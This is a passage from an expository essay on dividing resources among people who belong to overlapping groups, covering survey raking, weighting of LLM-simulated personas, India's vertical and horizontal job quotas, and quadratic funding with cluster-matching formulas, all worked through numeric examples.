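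The choice of which kinds of group get a pot also affects the result. Adding a fourth pot for cultures would reduce each of the others to 30 units. If almost everyone in N1 shared one culture, N1's people would control a large part of two pots, much as a moral view could gain by splitting into two. Each person would still have 20 units, but more of the total would go to purposes that N1's people share.

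Separate pots also do not correct for overlap within a kind. If Fay is a citizen of both N1 and N2, seven memberships share the nation pot, at 5.7 units each. Fay gets 11.4 units from it and everyone else gets 5.7, which brings Fay's total to 24.8 and everyone else's to 19. The allocator can fix this by counting Fay as half a citizen of each nation, both when it sizes the nations and when each nation divides its share. A Japanese resident on both a Shinto and a Buddhist roll would need the same treatment in the religion pot. These fractions are easier to justify than fractions across kinds, because the allocator only has to divide Fay between two nations and does not have to weigh citizenship against faith.

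### One group for every combination

Another way to remove overlap is to sort people into *cells* by their full combination of memberships. Cai and Dee share a cell because both belong only to N1, and the other four people each have a cell to themselves. Everyone belongs to exactly one of the five cells, so if the allocator gives each cell 20 units per member, everyone gets 20. This also works for Fay, who is a dual citizen, because "N1 and N2" counts as its own combination.

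With real groups, the number of cells grows quickly. Two hundred nations, 20 religions and 50 moral views would give 200,000 possible cells, and adding 100 cultures would raise that to 20 million. A cell of one person can't build a temple or run a school, so Ana and Eli would have to pool the units of their two cells to do what R exists to do. Tiny cells also reduce privacy, because anyone who sees how Ana's cell spends its money knows how Ana spends hers.

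The allocator must also avoid giving every cell the same amount, because people with unusual combinations of memberships would then get more. If each of the five cells got 24 units, Ana, Ben, Eli and Fay would get 24 each, but Cai and Dee would get 12 each because they have the same memberships and so share a cell.

Survey researchers have the same trouble with cells when they adjust a sample that has too few of some kinds of people. Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel (2009) explain in *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* that matching every combination of age, gender, race and income can spread the sample too thinly. It also requires a population figure for every cell, which often doesn't exist. An allocator might likewise know how many people live in N1 and how many practise R, but not how many do both.

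### Matching every total at once

Researchers usually solve this problem by *raking*, which needs only the total for each group. Each person has a single weight, which counts toward the totals for their nation, their religion and any other kind of group. According to Pew Research Center, raking is the most common way to weight public opinion surveys.

Suppose the allocator uses the six people as a panel to represent a larger population, in which half the people belong to each nation and half practise R. The weights should therefore add up to 3 for N1, 3 for N2, 3 for R and 3 for people outside R. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. The allocator takes one kind of group at a time and multiplies each person's weight by

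$$\frac{\text{target for the person's group}}{\text{current total for the person's group}}$$

N1 starts with a total of 4, so the allocator multiplies its members' weights by 3/4. N2 starts with 2, so the allocator multiplies its members' weights by 3/2. R now has a total of 2.25, and the people outside it have 3.75. Adjusting the weights to correct these totals moves the nations' totals away from their targets again, though by less than before, so the allocator repeats the cycle until the totals for both kinds of group match their targets.

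| | Start | After matching nations | After matching religion | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (N1, R) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Ben, Cai and Dee (N1), each | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Eli (N2, R) | 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Fay (N2) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Total for N1 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Total for R | 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

After one full cycle N1's total is 2.8, not 3, but some researchers have mistakenly stopped there. *Bounding MrP* (2026) compares regional opinion estimates based on full raking with earlier published ones that used only the first cycle, which doesn't guarantee that the totals match. The mistake did little damage, since the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 and the earlier ones were slightly closer to the results of four referendums, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.86.

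Raking never settles on a set of weights unless the targets for every kind of group add up to the same number of people. Japan's religious rolls list more adherents than the country has people, so an allocator would have to correct them first. Targets can also contradict each other. For example, both members of V belong to N1, so no set of weights could give V a total of 4 and N1 a total of 3.

Battaglia and colleagues also describe how to handle people who don't answer a question. If 4.3% of the sample won't state their income, the researcher can create a "missing" category, which is a residual group, with 4.3% of the population total and shrink the other categories to make room. They suggest considering whether to merge categories that make up less than about 2% of the sample or the population, since these can slow the process and produce very unequal weights, but they add that it may be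 important to keep some small categories. The choice is vital for a small religion, because after a merger its members count only as part of a larger group.

Raking can match totals for single groups and for some combinations of groups at the same time. An allocator that has counts of how many people in each nation practise each religion can match those counts and match the totals for moral views separately. This is worth doing when nation and religion are closely linked.

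When all six people are on the list, raking changes how resources are divided only if someone sets targets that differ from the true group sizes. Otherwise everyone's weight stays at 1. Suppose negotiators insist on equal totals for the two nations, and also for people in R and people outside it. Multiplying the final weights in the table by 20 units would give Eli 38 units, Ana and Fay 22 each, and Ben, Cai and Dee 12.7 each. Nobody counts twice, but Eli gets three times as much as Cai because he belongs to the smaller group in both divisions.

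### Weighting the people in AI models

AI researchers face these choices when they use language models to stand in for a population. They describe a fictitious person, such as a retired Catholic woman in a certain country, and ask the model how that person would answer a question. They then combine many such answers, and the weights they use determine whose views the result reflects.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, build their groups from combinations of age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. A language model selects the attributes that matter for a given question, always including age and gender. Each combination's weight is the product of the population shares of its separate attribute values. A language model then removes combinations that seem implausible, and Wu and colleagues rescale the remaining weights to add up to one. For each remaining group,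 the model generates several fictional people with different perspectives and predicts how each would answer.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the shares treats the attributes as independent and doesn't recover the true size of each combination. In the six-person example, two thirds of the people belong to N1, one third to R and one third to V, so the product for Ana's combination is 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 7.4%, although she is one sixth (16.7%) of the population. The product rule also gives 26% of the weight to three combinations that nobody has, such as N2 with V. The last two columns below assume that the filter removes exactly those three.

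| Combination | People | True share | Product of shares | Product after filtering | Equal weight per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1, R, V | Ana | 16.7% | 7.4% | 10% | 20% |
| N1, V | Ben | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20% | 20% |
| N1 | Cai, Dee | 33.3% | 29.6% | 40% | 20% |
| N2, R | Eli | 16.7% | 7.4% | 10% | 20% |
| N2 | Fay | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20% | 20% |
| Combinations nobody has | None | 0% | 25.9% | 0% | 0% |

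Even a perfect filter leaves Ana and Eli with too little weight and Cai and Dee with too much. An imperfect filter can do more harm. Wu and colleagues warn that it may exclude minority combinations that really exist, and a person with an excluded combination would lose all their weight.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on survey questions from 131 countries, comparing weights based on population with equal weights for every group. Equal weights gave the most accurate results overall, though by a small margin. With the model Phi-3.5, for example, the average distance from real survey answers was 0.267 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights, where zero is a perfect match. The likely reason is that the model's predictions tended to be worse for groups with large population weights. This pattern in the model's errors is no reason to let Ana count for twice as much as Cai. Wu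 and colleagues say that equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness.

Their experiments also show how much people with the same memberships differ, so neither Cai nor Dee can speak for both of them, even though they share a cell. With only one generated perspective for each group instead of several, the average distance from the groups' real answers rose from 0.27 to 0.38.

Other projects construct an artificial population first. *GenWorld* (2026) describes a city simulation that uses raking to set how many AI agents of each age and gender to place in each neighborhood. Raking needs only census totals and a starting table, which can be uniform. It preserves any relation between the attributes in the starting table, so a uniform start makes age and gender independent. Independence may do little harm for age and gender within a neighborhood, but it would be badly wrong for nation and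 religion.

Such errors occur in practice. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) reports that Nemotron-Personas-Korea, NVIDIA's set of one million fictitious Koreans, matches official totals for single attributes but fails on three combinations, including which university subjects lead to which occupations. Raking can't repair this if nobody knows the true combinations. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), researchers drew each attribute of 500 artificial respondents independently, which left totals off by up to 5.4 percentage points. Raking restored the totals but changed the panels' average score only from 17.56 to 17.71.

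Demographic totals may be the wrong thing to match if the aim is to reproduce people's answers. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) found that raking worked less well than choosing artificial people by how closely their answers to a personality test matched human answers.

Weighting also depends on who belongs to the population. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, sorted the million Korean personas by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces. None of the 204 cells was empty, so each could be corrected directly. The share of any group formed by combining cells differed by at most 1.81 percentage points from the resident register for April 2026, and by at most 0.56 points from the 2024 census count of Korean nationals. The register includes citizens who live abroad, but the census count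 does not. Both exclude foreign residents, of whom Korea had about 1.9 million aged 19 or over. An allocator that combined Korea's register with another country's count of residents would count a Korean emigrant living there twice, and no weighting within Korea would reveal it.

Some evaluations of AI models count each person once for each kind of group. Zheng and colleagues asked six models to invent characters and compared the characters' race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation with population figures. The overall score gives the three attributes equal weight. Zheng and colleagues leave characters with no identifiable religion out of the religion comparison, rather than putting them in a residual group, and report separately how often this happens. They note that a model could match the totals for every attribute and still get the combinations wrong. For example, it might create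 the right number of women and the right number of Muslims but make every Muslim a man.

### One person and several quotas

An allocator that guarantees each group a minimum instead of a fixed share has to decide whether someone who belongs to two groups counts toward both minimums. Under *one-for-all counting*, a selected person counts toward the minimum of every group they belong to. Under *one-for-one counting*, the person counts toward only one. *Matching Algorithms under Diversity-Based Reservations* (Aziz, Chu and Sun, 2023) uses these names and lists Brazil, Chile, Israel and India among the countries where the question arises.

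One-for-all counting resolves a difficulty with the original example, where the groups' proportional claims added up to 200 units. Suppose each claim is a minimum for the total its group's members hold, and everyone gets 20 units. N1's four members then hold 80 units, and the two members of each other group hold 40. This meets all four minimums, because Ana's 20 units count toward three of them. Under one-for-one counting, 120 units could not meet minimums totaling 200.

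This works for things that people receive individually, such as vaccine doses or jobs. It doesn't work when groups need the units for joint projects, since a unit that Ana gives to R's temple can't also go to N1's school. The counting rule should therefore depend partly on what the quota is meant to provide. If R's quota exists so that R's members are not shut out of government jobs, a job for Ana serves that purpose whatever other groups she belongs to.

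### Overlapping quotas in India

India has two kinds of quota for government jobs and university places. *Vertical reservations* set aside 15% of positions for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for Other Backward Classes and 10% for Economically Weaker Sections, which leaves 40.5% open to everyone. Nobody belongs to more than one of these categories, and a member who wins an open position on merit doesn't use up a reserved one. *Horizontal reservations* guarantee minimum numbers for groups such as women and people with disabilities within each vertical category and within the open positions.

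A person can belong to more than one horizontal group, as a woman with a disability does. Sönmez and Yenmez (2019), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?*, point out that the law doesn't specify whether she counts toward both minimums or only one. The question arises mostly in the states, because the central government has horizontal reservations only for people with disabilities, while several states also have them for women. Bihar reserves 35% of positions for women.

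The effect can be seen in an example with two positions and four candidates, adapted from Sönmez's *Minimalist Market Design* (2023). At least one position must go to a woman and at least one to a person with a disability.

| Candidate | Score | Woman | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amita | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Bhaskar | 90 | No | No |
| Chandra | 80 | Yes | No |
| Debraj | 70 | No | Yes |

Under one-for-all counting, Amita fills both the disability quota and the quota for women, so the other position goes to Bhaskar on merit. Under one-for-one counting, Amita fills only the disability quota, and Chandra fills the quota for women. One-for-one counting gives positions to two people from the protected groups instead of one, but Chandra is chosen over Bhaskar, who has a higher score.

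Sönmez and Yenmez favor one-for-one counting for two reasons. One is that under one-for-all counting, a candidate's place can depend on someone else being selected. If Amita withdraws, both positions must go to Chandra and Debraj to meet the minimums, so Bhaskar loses a place. In general, this dependence makes the best selection hard to compute and can leave several equally good answers. One-for-one counting avoids the problem. When Amita withdraws, Chandra keeps her position and Debraj takes the other. Fast methods can find the selection by matching people to quotas.

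Their other reason is that Indian institutions often announce set numbers of positions for pairs of groups, such as women from Scheduled Castes, or people with disabilities from Scheduled Castes. Whoever takes one of these positions fills only that quota, so this way of announcing positions already implies one-for-one counting. This reason is weaker because institutions could change how they announce positions. The state of Odisha requires one-for-all counting.

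Under one-for-one counting, the allocator must still decide which quota Amita fills. Suppose there are three positions, with one guaranteed to women and one to people with disabilities. If Amita fills the disability quota, Chandra and Bhaskar get the other positions. If she fills the women's quota, Debraj gets a position instead of Chandra, despite his lower score. Always filling the disability quota first would avoid this, but if Chandra and Debraj swapped scores, the same order would exclude Debraj despite his higher score. A fixed order can also leave a quota unfilled when both could be met. Suppose there are only two positions, Debraj is not a candidate, and the women's quota is filled first. Amita fills it, nobody is left for the disability quota, and Bhaskar gets the second position. Assigning Amita to the disability quota would have given Chandra the second position and met both minimums.

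New Zealand's prioritised ethnic counts have the same weakness, because they assign people to groups in an order set without regard to the consequences. Sönmez and Yenmez's alternative works down the list by score, giving the guaranteed places to the highest-scoring candidates it can while still filling as many of those places as possible. It assigns Amita and the others to particular quotas only after it has chosen who gets these places. Sönmez and Yenmez prove that, within one vertical category, this is the only rule that fills every position it can, fills as many guaranteed places as possible and never passes over a better candidate without a reason based on the quotas.

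Outsiders can find it hard to check whether the rule was followed. Chandra can contest Debraj's appointment only if she knows that Amita has a disability and could therefore have filled the disability quota.

### A quota inside a quota

The case for one-for-one counting is weaker when one quota is part of another. India's Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act of 2016 reserves 4% of government positions for people with disabilities, including 1% for people with blindness or low vision. With 100 positions, one-for-all counting requires four people with disabilities, at least one of whom is blind or has low vision. One-for-one counting requires five, because the person who fills the 1% quota does not also count toward the 4%. The 4% also includes 1% for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, and counting that quota separately would raise the number to six.

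In *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2019, revised November 2026), Aygün and Turhan argue for one-for-all counting in such cases. They say that because the Act places the 1% within the 4%, one-for-one counting turns part of a quota into an additional quota. They also show that nesting removes the technical objection. Their rule first fills the innermost quotas with the highest-scoring candidates who qualify. It then fills the wider quota, counting everyone already selected who belongs to it, and gives the remaining positions to the highest-scoring candidates left. In the example, it would select the top candidate with blindness or low vision, then the top three remaining candidates with disabilities, and then 96 people on score alone.

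Aygün and Turhan prove that this rule produces the best selection on merit that meets the quotas, and that nobody loses a place because another candidate withdraws. When several institutions choose from the same candidates, the rule also allows a *stable* matching, in which no candidate and institution would both prefer each other to what they have. These guarantees can fail when two groups overlap but neither contains the other, as with women and people with disabilities. Some cases with such groups have no stable matching, even with only two institutions.

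They describe the choice as a trade-off in which one-for-all counting is better for merit and one-for-one counting is better for affirmative action. But the number of beneficiaries also depends on the size of the quota. A legislature that wants five people with disabilities among every 100 can reserve 5% and use one-for-all counting, so everyone knows what it has promised. For nested quotas, this seems better than reaching five through a counting rule that the law never mentions. For quotas for women and people with disabilities, one-for-one counting has the stronger case, provided that the allocator doesn't fix in advance which quota a person like Amita fills.

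## How cluster matching discounts overlapping groups

Pots and quotas start from a list of groups and work out what each is due. Another family of formulas starts from donations. People give money to projects they value, and a sponsor adds a subsidy to each project, which is smaller when its donors belong to the same groups. The designers had to decide how to treat donors who belong to several groups, so their solutions seem like ones an allocator could copy.

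### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, consider a sponsor who wants to pay for public goods but doesn't know which ones people value. Voluntary donations raise too little because each donor ignores the benefit to everyone else. Majority votes don't measure how much a project matters to each person, so they tend to underfund small groups.

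Suppose Ana and Eli want a temple, which can be any size. When it has $F$ units of funding, one more unit is worth $6/F$ to each of them. Their combined gain exceeds the unit's cost until $F$ reaches 12, so 12 is the best amount of funding. If they rely on donations alone, each stops giving once another unit is worth less than one unit to them personally. Donations therefore stop at 6, half the best amount.

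*Quadratic funding* sets a project's total funding at the square of the summed square roots of its contributions:

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is what donor $i$ gives. If Ana and Eli give 3 units each, the temple gets $(\sqrt3 + \sqrt3)^2 = 12$, of which the sponsor pays 6. When the two give equally, each extra unit from Ana raises the total by 2, so she keeps giving until 2 more units for the temple are worth only 1 unit to her. This happens when the total $F$ reaches 12, so she and Eli each give 3.

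The general argument works the same way. A small extra gift from donor $i$ raises the total by $\sum_j \sqrt{c_j} / \sqrt{c_i}$ times its own size. A selfish donor therefore stops when one more unit of funding is worth this much to them:

$$V_i'(F) = \frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}}$$

The right-hand sides, summed over all the donors, equal one. One more unit of funding is therefore worth one unit to the donors as a whole, which is what it costs, so the project has the right amount of funding.

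Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, writes the sponsor's part as a sum over pairs of donors:

$$F - \sum_i c_i = \sum_{i \neq j} \sqrt{c_i c_j}$$

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. A lone donor has nobody to pair with, so draws no subsidy. Ten donors who give 1 unit each form 90 ordered pairs and draw 90 units in subsidy. Doubling the number of equal donors roughly quadruples the subsidy.

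Pasquini also proves that when donors have fixed budgets, the total subsidy is largest if they all divide their money among projects in the same proportions. If Ana and Ben each give 4 units to the same project, the sponsor owes 8, but it owes nothing if they back different projects. Sponsors usually scale all the subsidies down to fit a limited pool, so people who give alike take subsidy money away from other people's projects.

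### Friends and fake accounts

Now suppose Ana and Eli care about each other's benefit as much as their own. One more unit for the temple is worth $12/F$ to each of them. Under quadratic funding they keep giving until $F$ reaches 24, twice what it should be, with 6 units from each and 12 from the sponsor.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding overshoots whenever even one person cares about someone else who benefits from the project. The cause is a kind of double counting, of a benefit rather than a membership. Eli's enjoyment of the temple affects the total through his own gift and again through Ana's.

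Two people who cared this much about each other would have given exactly the right amount, 12 units in total, without a sponsor, so the subsidy is unnecessary.

When the matching pool is limited, extra money for one project leaves less for the people who value other projects. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two people value one project and a third person values another. Many others benefit from neither project but donate to the second out of concern for the third person. As the number of these donors grows, the second project's share approaches the whole pool, although fewer people benefit from it than from the first.

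Fake accounts exploit the same weakness. Someone who gives 4 units from one account draws no subsidy, but the same 4 units split evenly across four accounts draw 12. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) describes a suspected case on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that used quadratic funding for years. One project had 207 donor accounts that were all created around the same time, gave similar amounts and donated to no other project. If each had given $1, the subsidy would have been $42,642 before scaling to fit the pool.

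Checking identities would stop fake accounts but not coordination among friends or colleagues. Gitcoin gives the example of a company that tells four employees to donate to a project that benefits the company. All four are real people, but their gifts are not independent judgments. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, say there is no mathematical difference between "good" natural coordination and "bad" planned coordination. This makes it risky to treat collusion as a separate security problem. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes quadratic funding as part of a system for governing deployed AI agents, does this by leaving collusion and fake accounts to outside safeguards.

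### Discounting pairs of donors

Vitalik Buterin proposed an early remedy in a forum post, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. Since the subsidy is a sum over pairs, the sponsor can reduce it for pairs who often support the same projects. Each pair's subsidy is multiplied by

$$d_{ij} = \frac{M}{M + \sum_p \sqrt{c_{ip}\, c_{jp}}}$$

The sum runs over all projects $p$, $c_{ip}$ is what donor $i$ gives to project $p$, and $M$ is a number the sponsor chooses. Two donors keep almost all of their subsidy if their donations overlap little, but lose most of it if they put large sums into the same projects. No pair can draw more than $2M$.

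If three donors each give 4 units to one project and nothing to any other, quadratic funding gives the project $(2+2+2)^2 = 36$ units, of which 24 are subsidy, or 8 for each pair of donors. With $M = 4$, pairwise discounting halves the subsidy to 12. If the donors gave 100 units each, the subsidy would be 600 under quadratic funding and about 23 with pairwise discounting.

This method infers connections from the donations themselves, so it needs no list of groups, but it also can't distinguish collusion from shared conviction. A commenter on *Pairwise coordination subsidies* objected that people who support every climate project because they care about the climate would lose subsidy for being consistent. Buterin conceded that the scheme discriminates against genuinely strong preferences more than plain quadratic funding does. But he thought it often right to subsidize close-knit groups less,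 since they already have taxes or social pressure to make their members cooperate. Another commenter pointed out that two conspirators could avoid the discount by each persuading strangers to support a different fake project and never giving to the same one themselves.

### Pooling each group's donations

*Cluster match* uses a list of groups instead. It adds up each group's donations before taking the square root, so members of a group count as one large donor. Gitcoin describes this as putting them "under the same square root". If the four employees give 1 unit each, their project gets $(\sqrt{4})^2 = 4$, which includes no subsidy. Quadratic funding would have added 12.

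When a donor belongs to several groups, cluster match splits the donor's gift equally among those groups. Suppose $a$ and $b$ belong to group $G$, and $b$ and $c$ belong to group $H$. Half of $b$'s gift goes to each group, so each group has 6 units. The project gets $(\sqrt6 + \sqrt6)^2 = 24$ units, of which 12 are subsidy.

The two halves of $b$'s membership add up to one, but the formula still counts $b$ twice. If only $b$ gives, contributing 4 units, each group has 2 units and the project gets $(\sqrt2 + \sqrt2)^2 = 8$. One person has drawn a subsidy of 4 by belonging to two groups, as though two groups had agreed. Ana, who belongs to three groups, would draw a subsidy of 8 with the same gift, and Cai would draw nothing.

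Fractions that added up to one were enough to give everyone the same total when an allocator divided units in proportion to group size. They aren't enough here, because the formula takes square roots, and the square roots of the parts add up to more than the square root of the whole.

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen looked for a rule that resists collusion. When a person gives more, the subsidy should grow no faster than the square root of the gift. The same should hold when a group gives more together and when it brings in new members. They found that neither earlier method meets this definition. Cluster match fails even for one person, since $b$'s subsidy grows in proportion to $b$'s gift. Pairwise discounting fails when groups bring in new members. It limits how much subsidy a ring of fake accounts can take, but the limit grows with the square of their number. With $M = 4$, the limit is 1,520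 units for 20 accounts and 6,240 for 40.

### The original formula

Their replacement, *connection-oriented cluster matching*, also goes by the names COCM and CO-QF. It pools donations by group, as cluster match does, and it discounts related donors, as pairwise discounting does. Miller and colleagues give the original version in an appendix. In slightly different notation, the subsidy is

$$\sum_{g \neq h} \sqrt{\;\sum_{i \in g} \frac{c_i^{1/r_{ih}}}{k_i} \;\cdot\; \sum_{j \in h} \frac{c_j^{1/r_{jg}}}{k_j}\;}$$

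Donor $i$ belongs to $k_i$ groups. The exponent depends on whether the donor is connected to $h$, the other group in the pair. If donor $i$ belongs to $h$, or shares any group with any member of $h$, then $r_{ih}$ is 2 and the formula takes an extra square root of the gift. Otherwise $r_{ih}$ is 1 and the gift counts in full.

The calculation for $a$, $b$ and $c$ goes like this:

1. Start with group $G$ and compare it with $H$. Donor $a$ isn't in $H$ but shares $G$ with $b$, who is. That makes $a$ connected, and the gift of 4 shrinks to 2.
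2. Donor $b$ belongs to $H$, so $b$'s gift also shrinks to 2. Dividing by $b$'s two groups leaves 1.
3. $G$ therefore has 2 + 1 = 3, and by the same steps $H$ has 3.
4. Multiply the two and take the square root, which gives 3.
5. The sum counts the pair in both orders, so the subsidy is 3 + 3 = 6.

Lexicon's *Plural Voting Model*, which documents a voting tool based on this formula, works through the same arrangement of three people and also gets 6 for this part. Without the extra square roots, the result would be 12, as it is under cluster match.

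The extra square roots make the subsidy grow slowly. If all three donors gave 100 units instead of 4, their gifts would be 25 times as large, but the subsidy would be only 5 times as large, rising from 6 to 30. Miller and colleagues prove that the subsidy grows no faster than the square root of the amount given when one person, or every member of a listed group, gives more.

The extra square roots make the subsidy depend on the unit of currency. Suppose the three gifts are $4 each, and the sponsor records them in cents. The formula then reduces each gift from 400 to 20, so the groups have 30 each and the subsidy is 60 cents instead of $6. Buterin and colleagues list indifference to currency among the advantages of quadratic funding, but the original version of COCM lacks it. If the formula discounted every gift, scaling the subsidies to fit the pool would correct the difference. But when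 only some donors are connected, changing the currency moves money between projects.

Miller and colleagues abandoned this version for a different reason. Their groups overlapped so much that the formula often took the extra root of every gift. Projects then received nearly equal subsidies, and people at Gitcoin worried that good projects no longer stood out. The same thing would happen with nations and religions. If one Buddhist lives in a country, every Buddhist elsewhere has a connection to that country, and so does any of their compatriots who shares a group with someone there.

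One way to soften the test is to measure how strong a connection is. *Updates to Cluster Mapping / Matching!*, a forum post about Gitcoin's code, describes similarity scores between donors and groups based on a random walk. The walk starts at a donor, then moves to one of the donor's groups, to a member of that group, and to one of that member's groups. The score is the probability that the walk ends in the group being compared, and stronger memberships make a jump more likely. If $b$ belongs half to each group, a walk from $a$ goes to $G$, reaches $b$ with probability 1/3 and goes on to $H$ with probability 1/2. The score is 1/6, whereas the original formula would treat $a$ as connected regardless of the connection's strength.

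### The revised formula

The revised version drops the connection test and the extra square roots. It uses membership fractions $f_{ig}$ that add up to one for each donor and need not be equal. For each pair of groups, it ignores anyone who belongs to both:

$$\sum_{g} \sum_{h} \sqrt{\;\sum_{i \in g \setminus h} f_{ig}\, c_i \;\cdot\; \sum_{j \in h \setminus g} f_{jh}\, c_j\;}$$

The symbol $g \setminus h$ means the members of $g$ who are not in $h$. In the example, only $a$ is in $G$ and not $H$, and only $c$ is in $H$ and not $G$. Each belongs to only one group, so their gifts count in full. The square root of 4 × 4 is 4, and counting the pair of groups in both orders gives a subsidy of 8. Comparing a group with itself adds nothing, because $g \setminus g$ is empty.

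If every donor is the only member of their own group, the formula reduces to quadratic funding. The table compares the methods for different gifts from the three donors, with $b$ split equally between the two groups.

| Gifts from $a$, $b$, $c$ | Quadratic funding | Cluster match | Original COCM | Revised COCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 4, 0, 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 0, 4, 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
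| 100, 100, 100 | 600 | 300 | 30 | 200 |

Under the revised formula, $b$ adds nothing to the subsidy. The project still keeps $b$'s 4 units, but the sponsor pays 8 whether or not $b$ gives. The rule therefore goes further than counting $b$ once, which would give $b$ the same influence as $a$ or $c$. Miller and colleagues want to reward agreement between people who differ, and $b$'s support is weak evidence of whether the rest of $G$ agrees with the rest of $H$.

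In the last row, all three gifts grow 25-fold and so does the subsidy, which breaks the original guarantee. The guarantee also fails for single groups. If Ana and Eli, the two members of R, give $x$ units each to a temple and split their membership equally among their groups, the revised formula adds about $1.6x$, however large $x$ is. This happens because Ana also counts for N1 and V, and Eli for N2, so the formula treats their gifts as agreement between those groups.

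The formula leaves out $b$'s gift only when comparing $G$ with $H$. Suppose a fourth donor, $d$, who belongs to a third group, also gives 4. The subsidy is then 27.6 units, compared with 24 without $b$'s gift. $b$ adds 3.6 units because, in comparisons with the third group, half of $b$'s gift counts toward $G$ and half toward $H$. The same gift from $a$ adds 12.1 units.

### Whether people in more groups still count for more

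Miller and colleagues use the fractions to keep members of many groups from having an outsized effect. This works only partly, as the running example of six people shows. Suppose two of them give 4 units each to a project that nobody else supports, and each person is split equally among their groups. Quadratic funding would add 8 units regardless of which two people gave.

| Donors | Groups they share | Subsidy, revised COCM |
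|---|---|---|
| Cai and Dee | N1 | 0 |
| Ana and Ben | N1 and V | 0 |
| Ana and Eli | R | 6.5 |
| Cai and Fay | None | 8 |
| Ana and Fay | None | 13.9 |
| Ben and Eli | None | 16 |

The discount works as intended for Cai and Dee, who share their only group. It also removes the whole subsidy for Ana and Ben, even though only Ana belongs to R, because Ben has no group that Ana lacks.

Ben and Eli, however, draw twice as much as Cai and Fay, although in both cases two people with no group in common have given 4 units each. Each of Ben's two groups forms a pair with each of Eli's two groups, which makes four pairs. Halving the gifts lowers each pair's subsidy from 8 to 4, so the total is 16, rather than the 32 it would be if each gift counted in full in both of the donor's groups. In general, a donor who is split equally among $k$ groups and shares none of them with other donors counts $\sqrt{k}$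 times, because the square roots of $k$ parts of size $1/k$ add up to $\sqrt{k}$.

This is a milder form of double counting. The sponsor could cancel it in these cases by squaring each fraction. Ben would then count as a quarter in each group, and he and Eli would draw 8, as would Ana and Fay. It is less clear whether squaring would still work well when many members of the same groups give, since it would also shrink what people with several memberships add to a large group's pool.

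Extra memberships can also reduce a subsidy. The three gifts of 4 draw 8 units because $b$ belongs to both $G$ and $H$, but they would draw 11.3 if $b$ belonged only to $G$. So $b$ has a reason to hide the second membership. Ben has a reason to declare both of his when he gives alongside Eli.

### Discounting support and dividing entitlements

Cluster matching and group allocation both need a rule for people who belong to several groups, but they serve different purposes. A sponsor uses cluster matching to judge which projects deserve a subsidy. Donations are evidence of that, and two donations from people who think alike or look after each other are weaker evidence than two from strangers. An allocator who divides 120 units among six people wants to give each person their due, and sharing a nation with Dee doesn't reduce what Cai is due.

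Giving Cai and Dee zero therefore makes sense if the formula is setting a subsidy. If they want a playground, N1 can probably organize the payment, and a sponsor with little money might do better to support something that N1 and N2 would never have built together. But the zero would be indefensible if the same formula decided how many units the two of them received in total, because they would get nothing just because each belongs to only one group and it is the same group.

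Quadratic funding was not designed to settle that question. Buterin and colleagues explicitly assume that people already have a fair distribution of basic resources, such as equal starting amounts. Without this assumption, people with more money to give can direct more of the subsidy. Under full counting, Ana has 36 units to donate from and Cai has 12, so running quadratic funding afterwards would let Ana's extra memberships also influence how the sponsor's money is spent.

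An allocator can safely use membership fractions as long as it uses the same fractions to set each group's share and to divide that share within the group, without taking square roots between the two steps.

The allocator can also examine the list of recognized groups by comparing them two at a time to see who belongs to one and not the other. All of V's members belong to N1, which has two other members, so every unit given to V goes to people whom N1 already represents. R has a member in each nation, so a share for R supports something that neither nation covers. The allocator can use these comparisons to see where overlap is greatest without changing anyone's claim.

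Leaving out shared members is much harder to justify when the allocator is measuring claims. If it sized V by comparing it with N1, V would have no members left, so Ana's and Ben's claims would add nothing to its size. In cluster matching, omitting them means only that their support isn't treated as evidence of agreement between the two groups. The square roots would also need a new justification, because they compensate for donors who ignore benefits to other people, and someone who receives a share they are entitled to isn't donating.

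Moral views may be a partial exception. One reason to give V a share was the allocator's uncertainty about which moral view is right. If the allocator treats the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it, people who reached the view independently should count for more than people who copied it from each other. Ana and Ben might then count for less than two people from different nations who had reached V separately. That would be a reason to adjust the share that goes to V as a cause, but not to reduce what Ana and Ben receive for themselves.

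Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024), in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, present cluster matching as a general framework for public decisions, including those about AI alignment. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen suggest that a social media platform could use the same idea to promote posts that are popular with many different kinds of people. These uses are close to the original one because they also involve finding out how broad the support for an option is.

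An allocator could use both kinds of rule in turn. It might divide 90 of the 120 units equally, giving each person 15, and keep 30 as a matching pool for projects supported by different groups. Cai and Dee could still fund their playground from their combined 30 units. If Cai and Fay both gave to a bridge between N1 and N2, the pool would add to their gifts. Any advantage that people with several memberships kept under the matching formula would apply only to the 30 units in the pool, and the allocator could shrink the pool if that advantage seemed too large.

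## What happened when cluster matching was used

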